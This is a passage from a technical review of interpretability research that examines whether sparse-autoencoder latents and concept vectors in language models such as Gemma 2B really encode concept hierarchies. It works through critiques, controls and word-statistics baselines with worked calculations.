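
For every method except H-SAE, Grandien and colleagues drew an arrow wherever weighted coverage was at least 0.9 and then scored the arrows on coverage, so a high implication score was almost certain. They acknowledge that the rule "controls for" implication by design. Because they computed the scores on new images, a high score shows that the arrows were not accidents of one sample, but it cannot show that they link general concepts to specific ones.

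The other scores are less circular, but they also depend on the rule. Requiring high coverage tends to select frequent parents and rare children, which makes the parent more likely to be the less coherent of the two. The random baseline of 0.5 for abstractness is therefore too low. A better baseline would use pairs of unrelated latents with the same frequencies as the parent and child.

Three checks partly address the problem. Changing the threshold altered the size of the graph and some of the scores but mostly preserved the ranking of the SAE types. Leaving out the pruning steps did not change the main findings. Replacing weighted coverage with masked cosine similarity, the cosine between the parent's and child's strengths on the inputs where the child is active, lowered implication substantially, as one would expect, but the main trends remained.

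This last measure is closely related to coverage, however. If one replaces the strengths with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and the child is active on n inputs and the parent on m of those, the cosine is

m / (√m × √n) = √(m/n)

which is the square root of the coverage. The check therefore shows that the comparison between SAEs does not depend on one version of the rule. It does not test what would happen with arrows from a source that ignores activity.

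The new rule did produce a graph for the MP-SAE on CLIP, with about 504 latents. Its implication score was 0.12 and its abstractness 0.03, but its dominance was 0.94. Dominance can be that high because it excludes images where the parent is inactive, which here were most of the images.

Grandien and colleagues also tested some of the scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images whose classes form a known hierarchy. They treated each class as a latent that is active on its own images. Abstractness was 0.94 and sibling similarity 0.86, so a real hierarchy does score high on both. But they did not measure how often a false hierarchy would also score high, and ImageNet has no incoherent parents of the kind that abstractness fails to detect. The test also leaves out the four scores based on joint activity, because class labels have no activation strengths and an image of an owl belongs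 to the class of birds by definition.

### Starting from known families

An analyst can avoid the circularity by choosing the pairs before looking at any latent. Zhang and colleagues did this with groups of tokens that are certain to be nested, such as tokens beginning with "st" within those beginning with "s". For each group, they took the least frequent latent active on at least 70 per cent of the group's tokens. Over 58,104 comparisons, the smaller group's latent lay under the larger group's in only 0.8 per cent. In 39 per cent, both groups had the same latent, and in 29 per cent, neither latent lay under the other. In most of the rest, the larger group had no suitable latent.

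Group size alone does not explain the pairs in which neither latent lay under the other. These pairs made up 27 per cent of comparisons for two-letter beginnings, but only 1.4 per cent when the researchers replaced the smaller group with a random sample of the larger one. The latent for a letter tended to be active wherever that letter was near the start of a word, so tokens beginning with "tw" could end up with the latent for "w" instead of "t". Groups with more meaning did somewhat better, with lists such as weekdays lying under a latent for their wider group, such as time, in 12 per cent of comparisons. Gemma may not treat "st" as a kind of "s", so these results do not purely measure the SAEs' errors, but they do show that a hierarchy in the labels often fails to appear among the latents.

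Testing on known families can also create artefacts, as Zhang found in *HiPACE*. The study took 50 families from WordNet and used its formula for when a shared parent is more efficient to predict which families would be more prone to absorption. The registered measure was the share of a family's examples on which the strongest latent was the one that was strongest most often across that family. The study predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41.

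Family size explained most of this correlation. If each of K children has its own latent, the most common one comes first on 1/K of the examples, which is 25 per cent for four children and 10 per cent for ten. The predicted threshold also falls as K rises, because it contains the factor K/(K − 1), so the two quantities are correlated whatever the SAE has learned. After Zhang controlled for family size, the correlation dropped to 0.14.

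Zhang then developed a measure based on decoder vectors and applied it unchanged to new families. The correlations were −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another, and none of 500 random regroupings of the children gave a correlation as strong at either layer. The regroupings kept family sizes the same where possible but did not match the children on how common their tokens were.

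## Testing the angles between concept vectors

The vector claim is that the owl vector equals the bird vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. An analyst can test this without an SAE by computing concept vectors from lists of words and measuring the angles between them. This avoids absorption and other side effects of an SAE, which can distort the coverage tests because they all use latents. The best-known evidence comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which derives this arrangement from a theory of how language models choose words, then looks for it in Gemma 2B.

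### From a list of words to a vector

The theory concerns the last step of a language model, after the model has turned the text so far into one activation, λ. Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y), called its unembedding, and the model gives y a probability of coming next proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). In the theory, a concept is a set of tokens, and "owl" is a child of "bird" if every owl token is also a bird token.

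Park and colleagues define the bird vector, ℓ(bird), by what happens when one adds it to λ. Bird words should become more likely, but the odds of one bird against another should not change. Adding a vector ℓ changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by

ℓ·γ(y₁) − ℓ·γ(y₀)

The odds of "owl" against "hawk" therefore stay the same only if both words have the same product with ℓ. By the same reasoning, all bird words must share one product, and all other words must share a lower one. A suitable choice of origin sets the lower product to 0. Park and colleagues then choose the length of ℓ(bird) so that the product for bird words equals the square of that length.

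The vector ℓ(owl) − ℓ(bird) moves probability from other birds to owls. Adding ℓ(bird) must not do that, and in suitable coordinates this means that the two are perpendicular:

ℓ(bird)·(ℓ(owl) − ℓ(bird)) = 0

By similar arguments, the bird vector is perpendicular to the difference between the owl and hawk vectors, and the difference between the plant and animal vectors is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. The owl and bird vectors are not perpendicular, because the owl vector includes the bird vector as a component.

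The choice of coordinates matters a great deal. If one multiplies every unembedding by an invertible matrix and every activation by the inverse of its transpose, the model's probabilities stay the same, but the angles between unembeddings can change. This is more freedom than in factor rotation, which preserves angles. Park and colleagues choose the coordinates by whitening the unembeddings:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ)

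Whitening makes a vocabulary's unembeddings vary equally in every direction. Suppose the unembeddings are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so whitening halves the first coordinate. The cosine between the first two unembeddings is 0.6 before whitening and 0 afterwards.

Park and others use whitening because they argued in earlier work that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular. Whitening is their estimate of the coordinates in which this holds. Without whitening, the predicted right angles do not appear in Gemma. The claim is therefore about angles in one chosen coordinate system, and the model's output does not determine that choice.

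To estimate a vector from a list of words, Park and colleagues use a form of linear discriminant analysis. It looks for a direction along which the concept's words lie far from the rest of the vocabulary but close to each other. If m is the average of the whitened words and S their covariance matrix, then

u = S⁻¹m / ‖S⁻¹m‖

ℓ = (u·m) u

Gemma 2B has many more dimensions than most concepts have words, so the paper estimates S by shrinkage, mixing the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix.

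### The evidence from WordNet

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms as separate words.

The researchers first tested whether each concept has a vector. They estimated the vector from 70 per cent of the concept's words and projected the held-out words onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in the concept and 0 for others. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings, so that "owl" might get the vector for "sandwich", the held-out words also dropped to about 0. This is good evidence that the words of a category share a direction in Gemma, but the test covers each category separately and doesn't test for a hierarchy.

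For the hierarchy, they measured

cos(ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent), ℓ(parent))

The theory predicts that this test cosine is 0, and it was close to 0 for both nouns and verbs. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a parent's vector changes the probabilities of the next word. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average and lowered those of reptile words over mammal words by 0.06. The standard deviation for the reptile and mammal words was 1.22, so many individual pairs shifted noticeably. These changes depend only on the added vector and the two unembeddings, whatever the text, so the calculation measures the same geometry again and is not a separate test of the model's behaviour.

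They also claim that the vectors for a category's values, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a polytope, in this case a triangle. Every bird word should project onto the bird corner, and the triangle should be perpendicular to the animal vector. Their plots for Gemma roughly match this, with some scatter around the corners.

These results are narrow in scope. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method handles only concepts whose words are single tokens, which excludes pairs such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that the theory covers only the last layer, so it cannot justify claims about earlier layers.

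### Nonsense categories and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran Park and colleagues' code on five categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One category, listed in an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots for these categories looked much like those for animals. In a similar plot for emotions, joy and sadness appeared perpendicular, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They then replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones, and the animal categories still gave right angles and polytopes.

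Their explanation begins with whitening, which could make all the unembeddings perpendicular, apart from a small correction for centring, if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Any invented hierarchy of categories would then satisfy the theory. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so this cannot happen exactly, but two randomly chosen unembeddings are still typically nearly perpendicular after whitening. Whitened vectors in d dimensions have an average squared length of d, and the dot product of two random ones is typically about √d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√2,048, or 0.02.

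For polytopes, the critics argue that a random vector in a high-dimensional space almost never lies inside the shape formed by a few others. A triangle is flat, so it has no volume in 2,048 dimensions, and a fourth random vector will almost always fall outside it. Almost any four categories will therefore form a tetrahedron, so we can't infer anything about their meaning from finding one.

Park replied in a comment that the theory predicts more than the shape, because the words of each category should gather at its corner, though he acknowledged that they are somewhat dispersed in practice. However, the published plots use the same words to estimate the corners and to show the gathering, so nonsense categories would pass that test too. If all word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the average of 100 of them has the same dot product with each of those 100 and a dot product of zero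 with every other word vector, so all the words in the category project exactly onto its corner. Showing that a corner represents something the words have in common requires testing words that were not used to estimate it.

Park objected that the critics' plot for joy and sadness never used a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from their word lists, the cosine was 0.22 between joy and sadness and 0.68 between sadness and the difference of the two, so neither pair was close to perpendicular.

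High dimensionality alone also cannot explain a test cosine of 0. Let c be the child's vector and p the parent's. If they are perpendicular, the product of c − p with p is −‖p‖², and the test cosine is

−‖p‖ / √(‖p‖² + ‖c‖²)

which is −0.71 if both have the same length. Getting 0 requires the product of child and parent to equal the parent's squared length. The critics' argument therefore needs one more ingredient, which is that the parent's word list contains the child's.

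### Park and colleagues' controls

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines, and a revised version added several:

| Vectors | Words used | Test cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real concepts and parents | All | Close to 0 |
| Real concepts, random parents | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled unembeddings, same word lists | All | Close to 0 |
| Real concepts and parents | Separate 70 per cent sample for each concept | Close to 0 |
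| Shuffled unembeddings, same word lists | Separate 70 per cent sample for each concept | Around −0.2 |

Park and colleagues use the random parents to argue that the right angles are not a by-product of high dimensions. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast nearly uninformative. A random parent p is almost perpendicular to the child c, so the inner product of c − p with p is about −‖p‖², and the contrast mostly reflects the random parent's vector having nonzero length.

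The shuffled unembeddings are a better control because they keep the word lists nested. A shuffled child list might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent list would contain those three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". This control gives the same result as the real data when the test uses all the words, but not when it uses separate samples, so Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles in Gemma reflect meaning.

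### What nesting produces by itself

A simplified calculation shows how much of this pattern comes from the word lists. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so that no two words have anything in common. The parent has N words, the child has n of those words, and each concept vector is the plain average of its words. Then

p·p = N/N² = 1/N

c·p = n/(nN) = 1/N

(c − p)·p = 1/N − 1/N = 0

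The test cosine is exactly 0 whenever one set of words contains the other. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation for random vectors in an appendix. The result depends on averaging the word vectors. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six words whose vectors are perpendicular, in which they represent a made-up category by the sum of its three words. The product of this sum with the difference between a one-word child and the category is 1 − 3 = −2. Using the average of the three words instead gives 0.

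Now let the parent have 100 words and the child 10, and draw a separate 70 per cent sample of each. The samples contain 70 and 7 words. Each of the 7 child words has a 70 per cent chance of being in the parent sample, so the samples share 4.9 words on average. This gives

c·p = 4.9/(7 × 70) = 0.0100

p·p = 1/70 = 0.0143

c·c = 1/7 = 0.1429

test cosine = (0.0100 − 0.0143) / (√0.0143 × √(0.1429 + 0.0143 − 0.0200)) = −0.10

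If the parent is an unrelated set of 100 words, c·p is 0 and the test cosine is −0.30.

| Parent | All words | Separate 70 per cent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the child's words | 0 | −0.10 |
| Unrelated words | −0.30 | −0.30 |

A comparison with random parents therefore shows a clear difference even when the word vectors have no structure at all. The right control is a random set that keeps the nesting, as the shuffled unembeddings do. The calculation also accounts for their result of around −0.2. With separate 70 per cent samples, the test cosine is

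−0.3 / √(N/n − 0.4)

and this equals −0.2 when the parent has about 2.7 times as many words as the child. Park and colleagues call a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in a high-dimensional space, but partly overlapping word lists are enough to produce it.

With the real unembeddings, the test cosine stays close to 0 on separate samples, which nesting alone does not explain. This is probably because words in the same category resemble each other, so different samples of animal words give similar vectors. Suppose any two of the 100 parent words have a cosine of 0.1, and the child is 10 of them picked at random. The test cosine on separate samples is then −0.03, much closer to 0 than before, so 10 random animals could pass as a child of "animal" even if they have nothing special in common.

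A stricter control would replace each child concept's words with a random subset of its parent's words, matched in size. If these subsets give the same test cosines as the real children, the right angles are evidence that animal words are alike, but not that Gemma has a separate level for birds. Nava and Wyart similarly conclude that hierarchical geometry in language models need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

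### How far this applies to the actual estimator

These calculations use plain averages, while Park and colleagues use discriminant analysis. To compare the two, multiply the covariance matrix of a concept's words by their average m:

Sm = average of (x − m)(x·m − m·m)

where x runs over the concept's words. If every word has the same product with m, the second bracket is always 0, so Sm = 0. Mixing S with a multiple of the identity then only rescales m, and the estimator returns m itself. This condition holds in both of the cases above, so the figures of 0, −0.10, −0.30 and −0.03 apply to Park and colleagues' estimator as well.

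Real words do not meet the condition exactly. Park and colleagues describe their vectors as similar to averages, but they also found that words scatter more widely when projected onto the average, so the figures are only a rough guide to Gemma. Part of the effect should still remain, because the estimator sets the average inner product of a concept's own words with its vector ℓ to exactly ‖ℓ‖² and keeps the spread around this value small. Owl words are among those used to estimate the bird vector, so their inner products with it will also tend towards ‖ℓ‖², whatever the words mean.

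When each concept's vector is a plain average of its examples' vectors, some regularities hold whatever those vectors are. If a parent's examples divide exactly among its children, the parent's vector p is the average of the children's vectors c, weighted by their numbers of examples, so the products (c − p)·p must average 0 with the same weights. If there are also K children with equally many examples, and the differences c − p all have the same length, the average cosine between two siblings' differences must be −1/(K − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five.

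*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar figures for WordNet concepts. Averaged across layers, the cosine between child and parent is about 0.72, the test cosine is about 0, and the cosine between siblings' differences is about −0.30. The last two could result from arithmetic if the paper's parent vectors are averages over the children's examples. How far individual children's test cosines fall from 0 would be informative, because averaging fixes only their mean.

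### Vectors from separate texts

Nesting can't produce right angles if the parent and child have no examples in common. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this case with mathematical concepts, which form an exact hierarchy (every field is a ring, for example). A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept, so the texts about fields were different from the texts about rings.

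Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to the activations that two reasoning models produced on these texts, for 32 mathematical structures and 120 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors. The test cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random unrelated concepts, where the theory requires 0. For vectors of equal length, it depends only on the cosine ρ between child and parent:

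test cosine = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

The results therefore correspond to a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.10 for true parents and 0.02 for unrelated concepts. By this measure, a concept's vector was almost as close to perpendicular to its parent's vector as to a random concept's vector.

Noise probably explains some of this failure. Gangloff measured how well vectors from two halves of a concept's texts agree, and reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 for ordinary concept vectors in the middle layers. If that is a cosine, comparing a concept with itself would give a test cosine of −0.39, so 0 was not a realistic target. Whitening could make the noise worse, because it magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary. The test also differs from Park and colleagues' in using whole texts instead of single words and activations instead of unembeddings. The result shows that their estimator can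 fail to find a known hierarchy when the examples are separate, but it does not refute their finding about Gemma's vocabulary.

A second measurement corrects for this noise. Using ordinary concept vectors, Gangloff took the average product of the child's texts with the parent's vector and divided it by the same average for the parent's own texts, leaving each text out of the vector it was compared with. The theory requires a ratio of 1. The measured ratio was 0.72 to 0.85 for direct parents and 0.52 to 0.59 for ancestors two steps up, so the prediction fails by much less than the estimator's results suggest. But the rest of the study indicates that these ratios reflect how closely two concepts are related and not which one includes the other.

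The same idea would work for lists of words. An analyst could make one list of owls and two lists of other birds, A and B, with different kinds of bird on each, and compute

R = (owls · A) / (B · A)

where each name stands for the average vector of its list. R is about 1 if owls extend as far along the direction that birds share as other birds do, and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. No word appears on two lists, so nesting cannot contribute. For nonsense categories, B · A would itself be close to 0, which would show that there is no parent direction to test. A random selection of birds would also have an R of about 1, so the analyst would still have to show that held-out owls share a direction that other birds lack.

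## Separating the model from the text it learned

Using separate word lists rules out nesting as the cause of a hierarchical pattern, but the model's training text could still be the cause. Owls and other birds appear in similar passages, so a system that learned only which words occur together could pass the same test.

### How co-occurrence produces a hierarchy

Nava and Wyart work out what geometry such a system would have. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) their separate frequencies. Their measure of co-occurrence is

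M(i, j) = 2 × (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

M is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that meet three times as often, and never more than 2. On Wikipedia, its average value falls with the number of WordNet links d between two words, roughly as

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.05 for words three links apart. The theory assumes that M depends only on the number of links between two words.

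The vectors of word2vec come approximately from the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per word, and multiplying it by M scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues become the main axes of word2vec, so they determine which differences between words stand out most.

One example is a taxonomy of seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". A list for this taxonomy has 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the rest. When the list is multiplied by M, the entries for the other words stay at 0, because each of those words is equally far from "bird" and "fish" and the two contributions cancel. The entry for "bird" becomes f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and the entry for "fish" becomes −1.80. Every entry has been multiplied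 by 1.80, so the list is an eigenvector of M with an eigenvalue of 1.80.

Nava and Wyart's first theorem extends this to any taxonomy in which every word above the bottom level has two children. One can choose the eigenvectors so that each either depends only on a word's level or contrasts the two branches below a single word and is zero elsewhere. Their second theorem puts the eigenvectors in order, provided that f is positive and falls with distance. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a list in which all words have the same sign. Among the leading contrasts, those between broad branches have eigenvalues at least as large as those between narrow ones, because more words contribute to them. For the seven words, the fitted curve gives these values:

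| Axis | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| 2 | Animal, bird and fish from plant, flower and tree | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | Bird from fish, and flower from tree | 1.80 each |

The other three eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The main axes therefore follow the taxonomy from coarse to fine, although word2vec has no access to WordNet. Axes 3 and 4 have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of the two fits equally well, and an analyst may find a mixture of the bird–fish and flower–tree contrasts instead of either one alone.

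### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Real taxonomies are irregular and real co-occurrence is noisy, so the theorems can hold only approximately. To test them, Nava and Wyart sampled taxonomies of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 top words. For each one, they took the table of dot products between the words' actual vectors and compared its k leading eigenvectors with the k that the theory predicts:

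g(k) = (sum of squared dot products between the two sets of eigenvectors) / k

This is 1 if the two sets span the same space and k/15 on average if one of them is random.

Both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembeddings scored well above a baseline in which the researchers shuffled the vectors among all the words. They also scored above a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each taxonomy. The stricter baseline matters more because it keeps the same vectors, and so the same similarities between them, and changes only their positions in the taxonomy. Using smaller taxonomies of seven words raised the number of possible top words to 144, and the alignment was still above the stricter baseline for most of them.

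The word2vec result follows partly from the method, because Nava and Wyart computed those vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M. The test therefore shows only that individual taxonomies follow the average curve closely enough. The Gemma result is more informative, since nobody fitted Gemma to M. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues had found in Gemma.

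In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, alignment was above both baselines but far below that of the unembeddings, the vectors for output words. This may be partly because the inputs were single words without a sentence around them. The theory explains the unembeddings better than it explains the activations that most SAE studies examine.

### Learning broad distinctions first

An earlier paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), explains why a network would also learn the broad distinctions first. It studies a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as "can fly". The network has one hidden layer and only multiplies by matrices, so its training can be solved exactly.

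The solution depends on splitting the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among items, such as animals against plants, with the properties that go with it. Its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. If every mode starts with a small strength ε, the time the network needs to learn it is about

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the unit of time. Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

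| Mode | Singular value | With a hidden layer | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

A network without a hidden layer takes time τ × ln(s/ε) to learn each mode, so it learns all the modes at nearly the same time. Learning from coarse to fine therefore requires both a hierarchy in the data and a hidden layer, but it doesn't require a component that deals with hierarchies.

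Saxe and colleagues show that the order in which a network learns categories can also change. If intermediate categories such as birds and fish are very unlike each other, the contrast between them gets a larger singular value and the network learns it earlier. Finding that a network learned "animal" before "bird" is therefore evidence about the statistics of its data as much as about the network.

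Unlike word2vec, this network receives the properties as correct answers, so the theory does not apply directly to language models. But in both theories, a hierarchy arises because broad distinctions account for more of the data than narrow ones.

### What follows from the geometry

The hierarchy is present in Gemma's unembeddings, but a system that only fits co-occurrence would have much the same geometry. The geometry is therefore almost no evidence that Gemma has a mechanism devoted to hierarchy. Gemma may still have one, but showing that would take other evidence.

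The geometry also does not show that Gemma uses the hierarchy. The axis between plants and animals affects Gemma's prediction of the next word only if the activations vary along it, and the unembeddings alone cannot show whether they do.

### Distance without direction

Unlike inclusion, similarity is symmetric. An owl is as similar to a bird as a bird is to an owl, although every owl is a bird and most birds are not owls. Words that are close in a taxonomy can therefore have similar vectors even if nothing in the vectors shows which word is more general.

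Gangloff tested the two properties separately on 97 mathematical structures and 520 pairs, each made up of a structure and one of its ancestors. A graph links each structure to its direct generalisations, and the distance between two structures is the number of links between them, followed in either direction. The main measure was the ratio described earlier, which compares how strongly a child's texts and the parent's own texts point along the parent's vector.

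At first, the vectors seemed to respect inclusion. Direct parents had higher ratios than unrelated structures, with an AUC of about 0.90. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.50 is chance. But direct parents are also closer in the graph. Gangloff therefore compared ancestors only with unrelated structures at the same distance, and the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55 across four language models. The average ratios for one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model, show why:

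| Distance | Ancestors | Unrelated structures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Both columns fall steadily with distance. The ancestors' averages are somewhat higher, and the 95 per cent interval for this model's AUC runs from 0.43 to 0.66, so a weak effect of inclusion is possible. The test also leaves out direct parents, because two structures one link apart are always parent and child, so there is no unrelated pair to compare them with.

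The second test concerned direction. If vectors respect inclusion, a child's texts should score higher on the parent than the parent's texts score on the child. This held for 54 to 59 per cent of pairs, which is not reliably above chance. The formula for the ratio helps to explain the result. If v(c) is the vector of concept c, the ratio from child to parent is

r(child → parent) = v(child)·v(parent) / D(parent)

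where D is roughly the squared length of a concept's vector. The numerator is the same in both directions, so when it is positive, the test only compares D(parent) with D(child). With (1, 0) for birds and (1, 0.5) for owls, the ratio is 1/1 = 1 from owl to bird and 1/1.25 = 0.8 from bird to owl. Direction can therefore appear only if specific concepts have longer vectors than general ones. Even that would be weak evidence, because texts about a general concept may vary more, and averaging more varied activations gives a shorter vector.

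Gangloff then repeated the tests without a language model, representing each text as a list of its words and word pairs, weighted by how characteristic they were of that text and compressed to 512 dimensions. Vectors built from these lists showed the same decline with distance. Their AUC for inclusion was 0.50, and 47 per cent of pairs had the expected direction. When Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that the word-based ratios could predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance.

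This comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage because their vectors came only from the last token of each text. These vectors separated a concept's texts from all others with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.98 for word statistics. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the models' AUC to between 0.95 and 0.97. A test of distance and inclusion with averaged activations could therefore find something that a test with last-token vectors misses.

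### Membership that the vectors miss

The models do contain information about membership, which is also asymmetric. Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c" about 18 mathematical objects. The most useful are near misses, where the object belongs to a parent of the structure but not to the structure itself. For example, the symmetric group S₃, the ways to rearrange three things, is a group but not an abelian group, because the order of two rearrangements can matter. Closeness in the graph doesn't determine membership here, because S₃ is closely related to abelian groups without being one.

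Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones using the activation at the last token. The training data left out one structure, which was used for testing, so the probe could not memorize the answers. It separated true statements from near misses with an AUC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model. The same probe on word counts scored 0.20, well below chance. A probe given information about the object but not the structure scored 0.41 to 0.43, so the successful probe must have used the combination of the two.

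The ordinary concept vectors could not do this. Their AUC for membership ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, and texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, which form an abelian group under addition. Gangloff attributes this to the vectors measuring what a text is about. S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it often discuss the order of operations. The vectors also gave "the integers are a field" and "the integers are not a field" nearly the same score.

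Choosing different examples improved the results. Gangloff asked questions such as "Is x a c?", recorded the activation at the object's name, and subtracted the average for non-members of the structure from the average for members. The resulting vectors identified members with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89 on questions about other objects. But on ordinary texts about pairs of closely related objects, such as S₃ and the integers, the vectors gave the correct result in at most two of six comparisons.

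The probe's success is evidence that the asymmetry is in the model, but not that the model arranges its concepts in a hierarchy. A network that had memorised each fact separately could represent which statements are true. Belonging to a structure also differs slightly from one structure including another. A more direct test would compare statements such as "every field is a ring" and "every ring is a field".

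### Building a word-statistics baseline

These results suggest a procedure that an analyst can apply to any claimed hierarchy:

1. Build a second set of vectors from plain word statistics, using the same examples and the same method of averaging. For a claim about SAEs, train the same kind of SAE on averages of word2vec vectors over short passages.
2. Compute every statistic on both sets, including angles, coverage and the number of levels.
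3. Across all pairs of concepts, predict the model's values from the word-based values by regression, and repeat the tests on what is left over.
4. Test distance and direction separately. Compare ancestors with unrelated concepts at the same distance, and include near misses.

The choice of text determines what the baseline tests. Gangloff took word statistics from the texts used to compute the concept vectors, which tests whether the pattern was already in those examples. Nava and Wyart took theirs from Wikipedia, as a stand-in for a language model's training text. A pattern could be absent from the examples and still come from the training text, so a thorough analysis needs both baselines.

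The baseline also has to cover the whole vocabulary, not just the words being tested. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied months, whose vectors form a circle in both word2vec-style models and large language models. They removed every sentence in which two months appear together, and the circle survived. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, which still give each month its own pattern of neighbours. In the same way, "owl" and "bird" could have similar vectors because both occur near "nest" and "feather", even if they never occurred together. Removing only the count of how often "owl" and "bird" occur together would leave most of that similarity.

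Noise is another reason why regression can remove too little. Let m be closeness in the model, w closeness in word statistics and t closeness in the taxonomy. The correlation between m and t that remains after controlling for w is

(r(m,t) − r(m,w) r(w,t)) / √((1 − r(m,w)²)(1 − r(w,t)²))

If r(m,t) is 0.60, r(m,w) is 0.80 and r(w,t) is 0.75, no correlation between the model and the taxonomy remains after regressing out word statistics, because 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If noise makes up 36 per cent of the variance in the measured word statistics, however, the two correlations with w fall to 0.64 and 0.60, and the remaining correlation rises to 0.35, although the model still reflects nothing about the taxonomy beyond word statistics. One check is to replace the model with a second set of word vectors trained on different text. If these also show a remaining correlation with the taxonomy, the regression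 has not removed enough.

### When the baseline removes knowledge

Regression may also remove too much, because word statistics can contain real knowledge. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* describes three kinds of network, including a version of word2vec, trained on over 5 million words of speech to children. The networks' representations of 720 words showed that all three had learned complex relations of meaning. If a language model learns the same relations from the same word patterns, regressing out those patterns also removes the relations. Similarly, a psychologist who adjusted vocabulary scores for how much people read would be wrong to conclude that readers know no more words than anyone else.

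In another of Gangloff's experiments, concept vectors detected which technique a model was using in its written reasoning, even when the reasoning never named it, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.75. Word statistics did about as well, because a proof by induction contains phrases such as "base case" even if it never uses the word "induction". After Gangloff removed what the words could predict, detection among problems from the same field was no better than chance. But associating "base case" with induction is part of knowing what induction is, so this result does not show that the model lacks the concept.

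A remainder of zero therefore means that the statistic gives no evidence of anything beyond word statistics. The claim that a network's vectors place birds among animals can still hold if that arrangement came from co-occurrence, but the claim that the network has organised its concepts in a way that simpler systems do not requires a remainder reliably above zero. Publishing the original result, the baseline and the remainder together would let readers judge either claim.

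Some evidence suggests that language models share structure beyond that of simple word vectors. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how language models arrange about 300 words placed in short prompts. The models' arrangements matched each other much more closely than they matched those of two sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe. Agreement between models also dropped when the researchers shuffled words among the prompts, more so in deeper layers.

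This experiment did not test for a hierarchy, and language models have similar designs and training data as well as similar representations. The extra structure may also come from more complicated patterns in the text. Phrases such as "owls and other birds" show which word is more general, but a baseline that ignores word order cannot use them. Counting such phrases could provide a stricter baseline for direction. But a baseline can be too strict, because a text-only model learns its concepts from text. A baseline that captured every pattern in that text could account for all of the model's structure, even if the model had an elaborate hierarchy of its own.

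## Repeating the analysis with other seeds, sizes and methods

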